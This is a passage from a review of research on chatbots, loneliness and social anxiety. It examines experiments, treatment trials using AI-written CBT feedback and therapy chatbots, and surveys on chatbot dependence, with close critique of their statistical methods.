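One possible reason is that the students expressed far less empathy to Sam than to a fellow student. Li and colleagues suspect that supporting someone else helps people feel connected. Another possible reason is that a fellow student can invite you to a study group, which could help more than kind messages. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end.

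The comparison was slightly unfair to the chatbot, because the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Most of the students weren't very lonely, and Petrova mentions no measure of social anxiety. A student who dreads strangers might have found the human partner so stressful that she barely replied. Or she might have gained the most, because two weeks of texting a stranger who never mocks her is a mild form of exposure, and she would be surprised by how a person, rather than a chatbot, treated her.

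Loneliness cannot serve as a measure of social anxiety in these studies. Kim and colleagues cite a correlation of above 0.7 between the two, but even at 0.7 they share only about half of their variation. They can also move in opposite directions. In Hu's survey, feeling supported by chatbots predicted more social anxiety later but less loneliness. A chatbot could make someone less lonely and leave her just as frightened of people, and a researcher who measured only loneliness would record an improvement.

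### Why heavy users fare worse

The largest of these experiments cannot show that ChatGPT makes its heaviest users lonely, although headlines said it did. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

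The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. They did not measure social anxiety. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment can show whether one way of using it is better than another, but not whether using it is better than not using it. On average, people became very slightly less lonely over the month and socialised very slightly less. Both changes could be due to the season, because there was no comparison group that did not chat.

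In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the conditions they assigned. In the March 2025 version, they had reported that people who talked to the chatbot by voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time. Matching people on time weakens this comparison, because people with the expressive voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day on average and people with text for 4.4. Someone who chatted for five minutes a day was above average for the text group but below average for the expressive voice group. The matched comparison is therefore between keener typists and more reluctant talkers, and it loses the protection of random assignment, which applies only to comparisons between whole groups.

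The result about heavy users has the same weakness to a greater degree, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. People who spent longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These associations were small, but they held when Fang and colleagues allowed for each person's score at the start.

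Suppose two people start with the same loneliness score, and on day ten one of them loses her flatmate. She then chats for twenty minutes every evening and finishes the month lonelier than the other. The chatting didn't cause the difference, and adjusting for her score on day one cannot remove the effect of losing her flatmate. The adjustment also only partly accounts for differences that existed at the start, because a short questionnaire measures loneliness roughly. Among people with the same score, some are lonelier than it indicates, and they may be the ones who chat longest.

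Social anxiety could also cause both heavy chatbot use and a poor social life. An anxious person might find the chatbot easier to talk to than people, and so use it more and see fewer people, even if the chatbot had no effect on her. The researchers did not measure social anxiety, so they could not adjust for it. They also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the baseline would already include any early effect.

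None of this shows that heavy use is harmless. When the results came out, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use would necessarily have negative consequences, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. Testing that would require assigning daily use at random, for example five minutes to some people and an hour to others. Guingrich and Graziano came closest by assigning their Replika users at least ten minutes a day, nearly twice the average in the ChatGPT study. They detected no increase in loneliness, but with so few people they would have missed a small one, and ten minutes is far less than the hours of use that worry clinicians.

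### Two weeks without AI

People who have never used AI are hard to find, and new users may differ from people who have relied on it for years. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the effect of taking AI away from people who already used it. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

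Members of the one-day comparison group had also signed up to give up AI and had briefly done it, so the two groups should have had fairly similar expectations. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations, which are comparable to d.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
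| Loneliness two weeks after they ended | −0.16 | Yes |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that people also spent significantly more time socialising. But averaged over the two weeks, the increase falls just short of statistical significance. The gap between the groups did grow significantly as the days passed, as one would expect if people took a while to fill the time they had spent using AI.

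The deactivation experiment's effect on loneliness is about half the size usually considered small, and nearly the same size as the fall in loneliness among people who had just started using the chatbot Luda Lee. Both results could be true, since a virtual friend might ease loneliness while a work assistant adds to it. If they do conflict, the deactivation experiment should carry more weight because it had a comparison group.

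Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84% of participants, a fifth had never used it socially, and only about 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether AI use displaces contact with people, and provides little evidence about emotional support. Its results support a form of displacement that earlier writers on companion chatbots had mostly overlooked. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. These small exchanges would not usually be called social support, but they may be what the two-week group gained.

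However, only 7.7% of the written comments explicitly described turning to people in this way, and 42% described little or no change in social life. Others mentioned having more free time or paying more attention in conversations. In an exploratory mediation analysis, people who socialised more in the first week, or enjoyed it more, were less lonely at the end. This is a correlation, because only abstinence was randomly assigned.

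In the experiment, the effect of stopping on loneliness was practically unrelated to how long people said they used AI each day (p = 0.97). This counts against the idea that time spent with ChatGPT causes loneliness, because the heaviest users should then have benefited most from stopping. The effect was larger, however, among people who had had an account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so that stopping changes more of their day. Someone who has asked ChatGPT every small question since 2023 may have lost the habit of asking other people, even if they use it for only fifteen minutes a day.

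One reason for caution is that everyone knew what they had given up, and many people believe they would see more of their friends if they put their screens away. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, actual use did not differ significantly. If people misjudged how much they used AI, they may also have misjudged how much they socialised. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues allowed for the dropout in a separate analysis and got similar estimates. About a fifth of the two-week group who finished had broken the rules, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

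The researchers did not measure social anxiety, and the effect on an anxious person could be good or bad. Someone with social anxiety may avoid even asking a colleague how to word an email, because the colleague might think less of her for not knowing. ChatGPT lets her avoid asking every time. Without it, the student in the seminar might ask a classmate what the reading meant and discover that he had not understood it either, or she might ask nobody and arrive less prepared and more frightened than before.

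Taking a chatbot away should also show whether people were relying on it to stay calm. In this experiment, participants' emotional state did not change significantly when they lost their AI assistants, so on average they do not seem to have been relying on them in this way. This is unsurprising, because they mostly wanted help with their work, and Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because she is afraid to talk to anyone else would probably have refused.

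## Treatment trials for people with high social anxiety

Unlike most studies of everyday chatbot use, treatment trials recruit people because they are socially anxious. Participants' average SPIN score is often about 40, above the usual cut-offs of 19 to 24. But the AI in these trials is often used for a narrower purpose than a companion chatbot.

### Feedback from an AI or a therapist

Online CBT for social anxiety usually includes written feedback from a therapist, which takes about 15 minutes per patient each week, according to Stockholm University's *The CHAI Study*. Jón Ingi Hlynsson, Gerhard Andersson and Per Carlbring tested whether an AI could write this feedback instead. They published the results in October 2026 in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*.

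The researchers recruited 263 Swedish adults, three-quarters of them women, with an average age of 41. Participants had to score at least 30 out of 144 on the Liebowitz scale, and their average score was 73. The researchers screened them by questionnaire, without a diagnostic interview, and excluded anyone who had severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, or who was already receiving other psychological treatment.

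Everyone except those on the waiting list worked through the same nine-week programme, based on a Swedish self-help book. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the programme follows Clark and Wells's model and includes two modules of gradual exposure. In an exposure exercise, the student from the seminar might predict that people will laugh, then speak without her notes and write down what happened. She would send this in and get a reply of 200 to 350 words.

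Thirteen therapists wrote the human replies, ten of them psychology students in their last semester of clinical training. General-purpose OpenAI models wrote the others. Delaryd (2026), in *AI fick patienter med social ångest att må bättre*, explains that the researchers did not train the models on study data. They steered them with written instructions based on their earlier research into feedback, and had them work from the self-help book. The models received patients' homework but not their age or gender. A licensed psychologist read every AI reply before it was sent and did not change any of them.

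About half of the people who received feedback were told truthfully who wrote it, and the rest were misled. A fifth group did the programme without feedback, and a sixth group waited.

| Group | People assigned | SPIN before | SPIN after | People with a final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback (two groups) | 88 | 39.9 | 28.2 | 48 |
| Therapist feedback (two groups) | 88 | 40.4 | 24.2 | 48 |
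| Programme without feedback | 44 | 39.5 | 24.4 | 20 |
| Waiting list | 43 | 42.7 | 40.0 | 37 |

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) gives the therapist groups' final score as about 26, but their observed average in the paper is 24.2. The average for everyone who received feedback, from either source, was 26.2.

Treatment clearly worked better than waiting. In the main analysis, treated people finished with scores 13.6 points lower than people on the waiting list, a large effect (d = 1.23), although the waiting-list group had started about 2.6 points higher. Final averages of 24 to 28 were still at or above the usual cut-offs, so many patients had improved but not recovered.

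Only 53% of treated people gave a final score, compared with 86% of those who waited. The statistical model estimates the missing scores from the answers people gave before they left. If everyone who left had stayed at their starting level, the average score with treatment would have fallen by about 7 points instead of 13. Even under this pessimistic assumption, treated people would have improved more on average than those who waited.

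Patients also ticked which of 20 possible negative effects they had experienced. They averaged 4.4 with AI feedback and 3.7 with a therapist, a difference that was not significant. Nearly half of all respondents had felt more anxious at some point, as one would expect in a treatment that asks people to face what they fear. Eleven people reported suicidal thoughts, although the trial had tried to exclude those at risk. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the treatment.

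This treatment was very different from chatting with a companion chatbot. The AI wrote to patients about once a week about exercises from a book, and a psychologist checked its work. Patients could not spend hours asking it the same question, and the programme had them go out and practise among people. The trial therefore tests AI as one part of a treatment and provides little evidence about open-ended chat.

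### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

In the main analysis, people with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse than people with a therapist. This difference is much smaller than the four-point gap in the table because the analysis also uses weekly scores from people who later dropped out. In addition, the people in the therapist groups who stayed to the end had started about two points lower than their groups as a whole.

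The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial can also get that result by being too small. To show that AI feedback is about as good, researchers have to decide in advance how much worse it could be and still be acceptable. The Stockholm team chose 0.30 of the spread in SPIN scores at the start:

margin = 0.30 × 11.07 = 3.32 points

They then calculated a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The estimate's standard error was 2.41, so the interval is:

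1.15 ± 1.97 × 2.41 = −3.6 to 5.9

AI feedback passes the test only if the whole interval lies below 3.32. It fails because the interval includes true differences from 3.6 points in the AI's favour to almost 6 points in the therapists' favour. The trial showed neither that AI feedback is as good as a therapist's nor that it is worse.

The AI had little chance of passing, because the interval extends 4.8 points on either side of the estimate. Even an exact tie would have put the interval's upper end above the margin, so the AI groups needed to finish at least 1.4 points ahead. The researchers had planned for 480 people but stopped early, and they estimate that the smaller trial had a 50 to 60% chance of success. But the width of the interval they obtained implies a chance of only about 27%, even if the two kinds of feedback are equally good.

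A second analysis estimated a 79% chance that the true difference is within 3.32 points in either direction, a 17% chance that AI feedback is worse by more than that, and a 4% chance that it is better by more than that. The difference is therefore probably small, but if it is larger, therapist feedback is probably better.

The group without feedback did about as well as those who received it. If feedback adds nothing to the programme, any two kinds of feedback will produce similar results, even if one is poor. Matching a therapist's feedback therefore means little unless the therapist's feedback itself helps. Earlier research suggests that human support helps slightly, and with only 20 final scores in the group without feedback, the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

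The researchers registered the trial in April 2026, when recruitment was nearly over, so the registration is weak evidence that they set the margin in advance. Carlbring has received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback. Stockholm University reports that the team plans a larger trial to test equivalence properly.

### Whether patients' beliefs about the writer mattered

Before treatment, 74% of the people screened found the programme more credible with a human writing the feedback, and 14% found it more credible with an AI. These expectations did not noticeably affect the results. Patients told that an AI was writing ended 0.7 points less anxious than those told it was a human, with an interval from 5.5 points less anxious to 4.1 points more anxious. Patients who believed they had an AI might have improved less because they expected less, or more because they felt less judged,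 as Raveendhran and Foulk's participants did.

The deception was only partly successful, which weakens this test. At the end, patients rated their belief about the writer from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). Those who had AI feedback but were told it was human averaged 35, so they leaned towards believing it was an AI. Only patients who had a human therapist and were told so averaged above the midpoint, at 58. Some patients with AI feedback were convinced it was human, however. Carlbring says a few of them wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well, and that their therapist had chosen the right profession.

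The researchers did not ask whether patients feared the writer's judgement. Patients may have felt safer with the AI without becoming less afraid of people, and a weekly letter about homework may not frighten patients much, whoever writes it.

### Chatbots without a therapist

A smaller Swedish trial, *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026), had no therapist and let people talk to the AI whenever they liked, up to 75 messages a day. It randomly assigned 102 adults to one of two chatbots or a waiting list for four weeks. One chatbot gave CBT, including exposure, and the other gave psychodynamic therapy, which treats anxiety as a reaction to feelings the person is not fully aware of. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a second AI agent checked each reply against the treatment plan.

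After four weeks, people who used the psychodynamic chatbot scored 5.3 points lower on the SPIN than people on the waiting list, and people who used the CBT chatbot scored 2.2 points lower. Neither difference was significant. People on the waiting list improved by 6.6 points without treatment. The researchers suspect that filling in weekly questionnaires made people notice and confront their avoidance, but regression to the mean could also explain the improvement.

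A month later, the difference from the waiting list had grown to 7.9 points for the psychodynamic chatbot, which was significant, and 6.2 points for the CBT chatbot. But the psychodynamic group had started 2.3 points below the waiting list, and the published difference includes that gap. Subtracting it leaves an advantage of about 5.6 points, slightly less than the CBT chatbot's, so the trial gives no good reason to prefer either. The researchers' stated analysis plan also limited comparisons with the waiting list to the end of treatment. By the later measurement, some people on the waiting list may have started treatment themselves, since they were allowed to do so after four weeks, according to the registry entry, *AI-Assisted 4-Week Psychodynamic Therapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Via Smartphone* (2026), which calls the pilot STePS-Ai.

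The app encrypted all conversations on people's phones, so the researchers don't know how much anyone chatted. They also can't tell whether people in the CBT group did the exposure exercises or only talked about them. One participant found it easier to be themselves with the AI than with a human, whose expectations they would have tried to meet. Another wanted limits on daily use because the app "just keeps responding no matter what", the lack of friction that worries Aboujaoude.

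Among the 45 chatbot users who answered questions about negative effects, 31 attributed at least one to the treatment, most often unpleasant memories. People who said they had a diagnosis of ADHD or autism, about 30% of participants, finished about 6.6 points worse than others who had started at the same level. The researchers suggest these users may need more structure or some human support.

Trials of a structured app-based course offer a comparison for judging whether talking to a chatbot adds anything. Alena is a smartphone app that delivers CBT for social anxiety in modules, without a therapist. *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety* (2025) reports two randomised trials of it, one with 102 women aged 18 to 35 and one with 248 men and women aged 18 to 75. All participants scored at least 30 on the SPIN at the start. Half of the app users completed at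 least 91% of the programme in the first trial and at least 85% in the second. Adverse events were about as common with the app as on the waiting list.

| Treatment | Length | Fall in SPIN with treatment | Fall on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online CBT, therapist feedback | 9 weeks | 14.2 | 2.7 |
| Online CBT, AI feedback | 9 weeks | 11.6 | 2.7 |
| Psychodynamic chatbot | 4 weeks | 9.6 | 6.6 |
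| CBT chatbot | 4 weeks | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Alena, first trial | 6 weeks | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| Alena, second trial | 8 weeks | 12.9 | 7.5 |

Treated people improved by 9 to 14 points in every trial. Improvement among people on the waiting lists varied a lot proportionally, which partly explains why the effect size in Stockholm (1.23) is so much larger than Alena's (0.47 and 0.42). Someone who reads only that chatbot users improved by 9 points could easily credit the chatbot with the 6 or 7 points that people improved while waiting.

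Alena's users improved by 5.4 to 5.7 points more than people on the waiting list. Users of the two chatbots had about the same advantage eight weeks after starting, once the difference between the groups at the start is subtracted. Nobody has compared the chatbots with Alena directly, and the chatbot trial was small, but so far there is no sign that conversation with an AI reduces social anxiety more than a structured course on a phone.

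### Chatbots that raise anxiety on purpose

Exposure therapy works only if the situation is frightening, so the calm that draws anxious people to chatbots is a drawback in this treatment. Two research groups have built chatbots designed to be moderately frightening.

In *VChatter*, Zhang, Tsang and Peng (2024) first surveyed 36 people through a Chinese university forum. People with Liebowitz social anxiety scores between 30 and 59 rated the idea of a helpful virtual conversation partner at 6.33 out of 7, while those with scores of 60 or more rated it at 4.74. Six of the most anxious people had little or no interest and said they did not want to take part in any social interaction. This suggests that the people most afraid of others are not necessarily the keenest to talk to a machine.

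VChatter uses GPT-4 to play several characters with voices and animated faces. A "therapist" asks what the user fears and plans six days of scenes, two each at low, medium and high difficulty. In an easy scene, which takes about ten minutes, the user might order food in a café from a server of the opposite sex. A hard scene takes about half an hour and involves two characters at once, for example in a game of truth or dare. After each scene, the user tells the therapist how it went and gets advice for the next one.

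Ten people with Liebowitz scores of at least 60 tried VChatter. Their average score on a social anxiety scale for adolescents fell from 57.9 to 52.2, and the test result implies that all or nearly all of them improved. The study had no comparison group, and participants repeated the questionnaire only days later, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement was due to VChatter.

The characters may also be too kind. Zhang and colleagues instructed them to use gentle words even when playing someone irritable, and to rescue the conversation if the user got stuck. Users could also rewrite a scene that seemed too hard. If people learn from being surprised that nobody rejects them, they can't learn much from a character designed to be friendly. One user liked the therapist's advice to think of strangers as robots. This probably made strangers less frightening, but it sounds like a new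 safety behaviour, since the user still hasn't found out how strangers who might judge them would react. Participants also said they preferred the virtual scenes to real-life exposure, which is worrying if the scenes are meant to lead to it.

In a study of 19 young adults, Wang and colleagues tested a chatbot that writes scripts for imaginal exposure, in which people face a feared event by picturing it in detail. Many people find it hard to write a vivid enough script by themselves. The chatbot draws out the details over 10 to 15 exchanges, then describes the event as if it were happening now, with "you" as the main character. Users are meant to feel anxious as they listen, but to stay within a "window of tolerance" in which they can keep going.

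Five therapists with an average of 15 years' experience tried the tool, which they had helped to design. One said the recording might raise anxiety slightly, but within a useful range. However, the researchers did not measure users' anxiety while they listened. The therapists had also recommended using everyday details rather than catastrophic outcomes. That makes the scenes easier to bear, but the student might never picture the outcome she fears, in which the whole seminar laughs at her.

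The users completed 88 exercises in two weeks, or between four and five each, whereas imaginal exposure homework normally involves listening every day. Parties and job interviews were the most popular scenes. One user said the tool had kept them from imagining the worst about meeting a new roommate. Another complained that it "just regurgitated what I said to it" and taught them nothing about what the situation meant.

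### Who is missing from the trials

| Study | Entry requirement | Average at the start | People with a final score | Latest published follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm feedback trial | Liebowitz 30 or more | SPIN 40.5 | 153 of 263 | End of treatment |
| Two chatbots (STePS-Ai) | Liebowitz 30 or more | SPIN about 41 | 75 of 102 | One month |
| Alena, both trials | SPIN 30 or more | Not given in the summary | About 321 of 350 | End of treatment |
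| VChatter | Liebowitz 60 or more | 57.9 on a scale for adolescents | 10 of 10 | End of the six days |
| Scene-writing chatbot | No "severe" scores | SPIN 20 | 19 completed | End of the two weeks |

The two Swedish trials included people with serious social anxiety, but Wang and colleagues' test of the scene-writing chatbot did not. Wang and colleagues class SPIN scores above 40 as severe, so they would have excluded about half of the Stockholm patients. Their own participants averaged 20, which counts as no social anxiety under the same classification.

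Both Swedish trials excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. This is sensible, but people in these groups also use ordinary chatbots, which don't screen anyone. Volunteers for an AI trial are probably more open to AI than most patients. In Stockholm, 83% of volunteers already used it. The people in the VChatter survey who wanted no social contact, even with a machine, would be unlikely to sign up.

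Dropout was highest among people who received treatment. In STePS-Ai, 46 of the 68 chatbot users gave a final score, compared with 29 of the 34 people who waited. Some users may have left because exposure frightened them, and others because they felt better. These explanations have opposite implications for whether the treatment suits very anxious people, and we can't tell from the final scores of those who stayed which is correct.

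Almost nothing is known about whether the gains last. The Stockholm researchers are due to finish collecting three- and six-month scores by February 2027. According to ISRCTN, gains from the same programme lasted up to five years in earlier trials, but therapists guided those courses, so the results may not apply to one with AI feedback.

None of these studies reports observing participants with other people. The SPIN includes items about behaviour, such as "I avoid going to parties", so a lower score is some evidence that improvements transfer to social situations. But after nine weeks of reading that avoidance is the problem, a patient may change her answers before she changes her behaviour. Researchers could measure behaviour directly by asking people to give a short talk before and after treatment, or by counting their comments in meetings, as the teaching assistants did at Columbia.

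### How many people a trial would need

It would be useful to know whether chatbots help very anxious people more or less than mildly anxious ones. The trials are much too small to show this. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula for the total number of people is:

*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 31.4 ÷ *d*²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For an effect of *d* = 0.3, *N* is about 350.

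Suppose researchers then split those 350 people into a more anxious and a less anxious half, and estimate the chatbot's effect in each. Each estimate now rests on half as many people, so its variance (the square of its standard error) is twice as large. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances together, so the variance of the difference is four times that of the overall effect. The trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size:

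*N* ≈ 4 × 31.4 ÷ (difference in *d*)²

| What researchers want to detect | Example | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| An overall effect of 0.3 | 0.3 in everyone | About 350 |
| A difference of 0.3 between the halves | 0.45 in one half, 0.15 in the other | About 1,400 |
| A difference of 0.15 between the halves | 0.375 in one half, 0.225 in the other | About 5,600 |

In the middle row, a trial would need 1,400 people even if the chatbot helped one half of the participants three times as much as the other. The table's figures count only people with final scores. If only 55% stay to the end, as in the Stockholm feedback groups, the trial would have to recruit about 2,500. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes a trial of 995 distressed students not selected for social anxiety. That trial would be too small, and it also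 divided its participants among three groups.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by analysing everyone's exact score instead of splitting people into halves, which treats someone just above the middle like someone at the top. If the benefit rises or falls steadily with anxiety, this analysis needs roughly 900 people instead of 1,400. Adjusting for each person's starting score also makes the estimates more precise. The Stockholm, STePS-Ai and Alena trials all used the SPIN, so their researchers could pool the data. But the four trials had only 715 participants between them and tested quite different treatments.

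A trial that recruits only very anxious people avoids most of the problem. With final scores from about 350 people, it could show whether a chatbot helps them by 0.3 standard deviations or more, though not whether it helps anyone else. That size is realistic, since Alena's second trial and the Stockholm trial each recruited about 250 people. For a highly anxious person deciding whether to use a chatbot, whether it helps very anxious people is the question that matters most.

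## Surveys linking social anxiety with dependence on chatbots

In the treatment trials, people used an AI for a set purpose and a set number of weeks. Most chatbot users decide for themselves when to start and stop, and researchers study them mainly through surveys. In these surveys, people with more social anxiety tend to score higher on dependence. Anxiety may lead people to depend on chatbots, dependence may make them more anxious, or something else, such as loneliness, may cause both. Few of the surveys can tell these explanations apart, and their definitions of dependence differ.

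### What the questionnaires measure

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that is hard to reduce and displaces other support or activities. Few questionnaires measure exactly that.

| What researchers measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Amount of use | Minutes a day, or days a week |
| Problematic use (six items) | "I spend a lot of time thinking about CAI" (conversational AI) |
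| Problematic use (ten items) | "I have lost interest in previously enjoyable activities due to using AI conversational agents" |
| Reliance (eight items) | Relying on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions |
| Perceived support (20 items) | "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for" |

The six-item scale began as a questionnaire about Facebook. Researchers later changed "Facebook" to "social media", and Hu, Mao and Kim (2023), in *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI*, changed "social media" to "CAI". Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, describe this history and use the same items. Someone could agree with the item in the table for reasons other than problematic use, such as writing a thesis on chatbots.

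*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) adapted the ten-item scale from one about ChatGPT. Several items describe real harm, such as losing sleep or hiding one's use from family, but others are milder. The student from the seminar might strongly agree that she spends more and more time with AI, becomes absorbed in it and turns to it when she feels helpless or anxious, but strongly disagree with the other seven items. Her average would then be (3 × 5 + 7 × 1) ÷ 10, or 2.2 out of 5. That is higher than at least 78% of the 114 adults Suh and colleagues surveyed, although she wouldn't have reported losing control or any harm to her life.

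Frequent use is a poor guide to dependence. A student might spend three hours a day with a chatbot on coursework and forget about it at weekends, while another chats for only twenty minutes a day but can't sleep without it. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* therefore treats daily use and dependence as separate, and interprets a high score on its eight-item scale as strong reliance, which may be harmless.

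Survey data support separating the amount of chatbot use from problematic use. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots for *The heterogeneous effects of AI companionship* and found that problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not. Among the adults surveyed by Suh and colleagues, frequency of use and problematic use had a correlation of 0.44, which means they shared only about a fifth of their variation. The amount of use is still relevant, since the heaviest users in the experiment by Fang and colleagues also scored higher on dependence.

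### Who wants a chatbot's help with social anxiety

If anxious people are more likely to become dependent on chatbots, one reason could be that chatbots appeal to them more in the first place. In spring 2024, Wang and colleagues asked 159 people, mostly in their late teens and early twenties, whether they would use a generative AI chatbot for support with social anxiety. Of the 65 who scored 20 or less on the SPIN, 16 were not interested and 11 were definitely willing. Of the 41 who scored above 40, only 3 were not interested and 12 were definitely willing.

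People in the two most anxious groups had about three times the odds of giving a more willing answer, after adjusting for their experience with chatbots. But people with mild or moderate symptoms were about as willing as people with none.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people with severe symptoms also trusted chatbots more readily. The statistical evidence is indirect. In the survey, severe anxiety was associated with willingness to use chatbots, and willingness was associated with trust (a correlation of 0.30), but this doesn't guarantee that severe anxiety is associated with trust. The conclusion depends more on follow-up interviews with 17 respondents. Those with severe symptoms valued a chatbot's apparent empathy and the feeling that it did not judge them, while those with milder symptoms cared more about accuracy and control. Some who had seen human therapists for a long time preferred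 a chatbot to an inadequate therapist.

This seems to conflict with the VChatter survey, in which the most anxious people were the least keen on a virtual conversation partner. But VChatter offers practice in talking to people, which a very anxious person may dread, whereas Wang and colleagues asked about support.

Being willing to use a chatbot is also very different from depending on one. Wang and colleagues counted 111 respondents as showing signs of social anxiety, and only 9 of them had ever used a chatbot to cope with it. More than half of the 111 had not sought help from any source. These figures are from early 2024, and chatbot use has grown a great deal since then.

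The survey's exclusions may also make the pattern look clearer than it is. Wang and colleagues received 332 responses but kept only 159, partly because they removed people whose answers seemed inconsistent, such as those who said they had social anxiety but scored very low on the SPIN. This keeps out careless respondents, but it may also have removed people who had recovered or hid their anxiety well.

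### The same variables in different orders

Much of the later research builds on the 2023 survey by Hu, Mao and Kim, who studied Chinese adults aged 18 to 59. They proposed that social anxiety leads to loneliness, loneliness to rumination (going over one's troubles again and again), and rumination to problematic use of conversational AI. In a passage quoted in PsyPost's *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent* (2023), they suggested that a chatbot offers a relaxed "pseudo-interpersonal experience" that becomes a comfort zone.

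They also asked how much of a mind people attributed to the AI. Social anxiety was more strongly linked with problematic use among those who attributed more. This is surprising, because mind perception theory suggests that anxious people relax with a machine when they think it feels nothing. Perhaps people need different things from a chatbot to relax with it than to depend on it. The student may be able to confide in something mindless, but she probably wouldn't spend every evening with it unless it felt as if somebody was there. However, rumination was less strongly linked with problematic use among people who attributed more of a mind to the AI, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

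Three studies from 2026 put similar variables in other orders. Li, Shi and colleagues surveyed 400 students at a university in western China. In their model, loneliness leads to social anxiety, which weakens students' self-control and makes it harder for them to limit their chatbot use. In *How self-efficacy influences Chinese university students' GenAI dependency*, Li, Zhou and colleagues began with self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can manage what they set out to do, and placed social anxiety and rumination between self-efficacy and dependency. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, a survey of 395 adult users in China, modeled social anxiety as leading to dependence, which in turn lowers psychological resilience.

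The strength of the link also varies. Social anxiety had a correlation of 0.62 with dependence among the 395 adults, but only 0.28 with problematic use among the 400 students. Once Li, Shi and colleagues controlled for loneliness and self-control, the student figure fell to 0.07, which was not significant. Oddly, they still report a significant path from loneliness to problematic use through social anxiety alone, even though that path depends on the non-significant link between social anxiety and problematic use.

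The difference may come partly from what the scales measure, since reliance is broader than problematic use, and partly from how people answer questionnaires. Someone who tends to agree with statements will score high on both social anxiety and dependence, even if the two are unrelated. In the survey of 395 adults, a single common factor accounted for 46% of the variation in all the answers, compared with 13% in the student survey. The higher figure could mean that the traits really go together, or that many people answered every question in much the same way.

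In the same survey, the link between social anxiety and dependence was slightly weaker among people with more support from friends and family. Each extra point of social anxiety was associated with 0.56 extra points of dependence among people with little support, and 0.42 among those with a lot. This difference explained less than 1% of the variation in dependence. Dependence accounted for only about a tenth of the link between social anxiety and low resilience, so most of that link would presumably exist without chatbots.

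### Why one survey cannot choose between them

A significant path in a mediation analysis isn't evidence for the order of variables that the researchers chose. The data published by Li, Shi and colleagues show why. In their sample, loneliness correlated with social anxiety at 0.328 and with problematic use at 0.411, and social anxiety correlated with problematic use at 0.276. These three correlations are enough to calculate the indirect path for any order of the variables, by multiplying the link between the first two by the link between the last two after allowing for the first.

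| Assumed order | Indirect path |
|---|---|
| Loneliness → social anxiety → problematic use | 0.328 × 0.158 = 0.05 |
| Social anxiety → loneliness → problematic use | 0.328 × 0.359 = 0.12 |
| Problematic use → loneliness → social anxiety | 0.411 × 0.258 = 0.11 |

With 400 people, all three paths would be statistically significant. The top row is a simplified version of the order that Li, Shi and colleagues preferred, and the middle row is close to the order in Hu, Mao and Kim. In the bottom row, chatbot use comes first and makes people lonely and then anxious. If that were the true order, universities and designers would need to respond very differently. Each model reproduces the three correlations exactly, so they all fit the data equally well.

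The order with the largest path isn't necessarily the right one, because the path's size depends partly on how accurately each questionnaire measures its subject. An unmeasured cause could also produce all three correlations.

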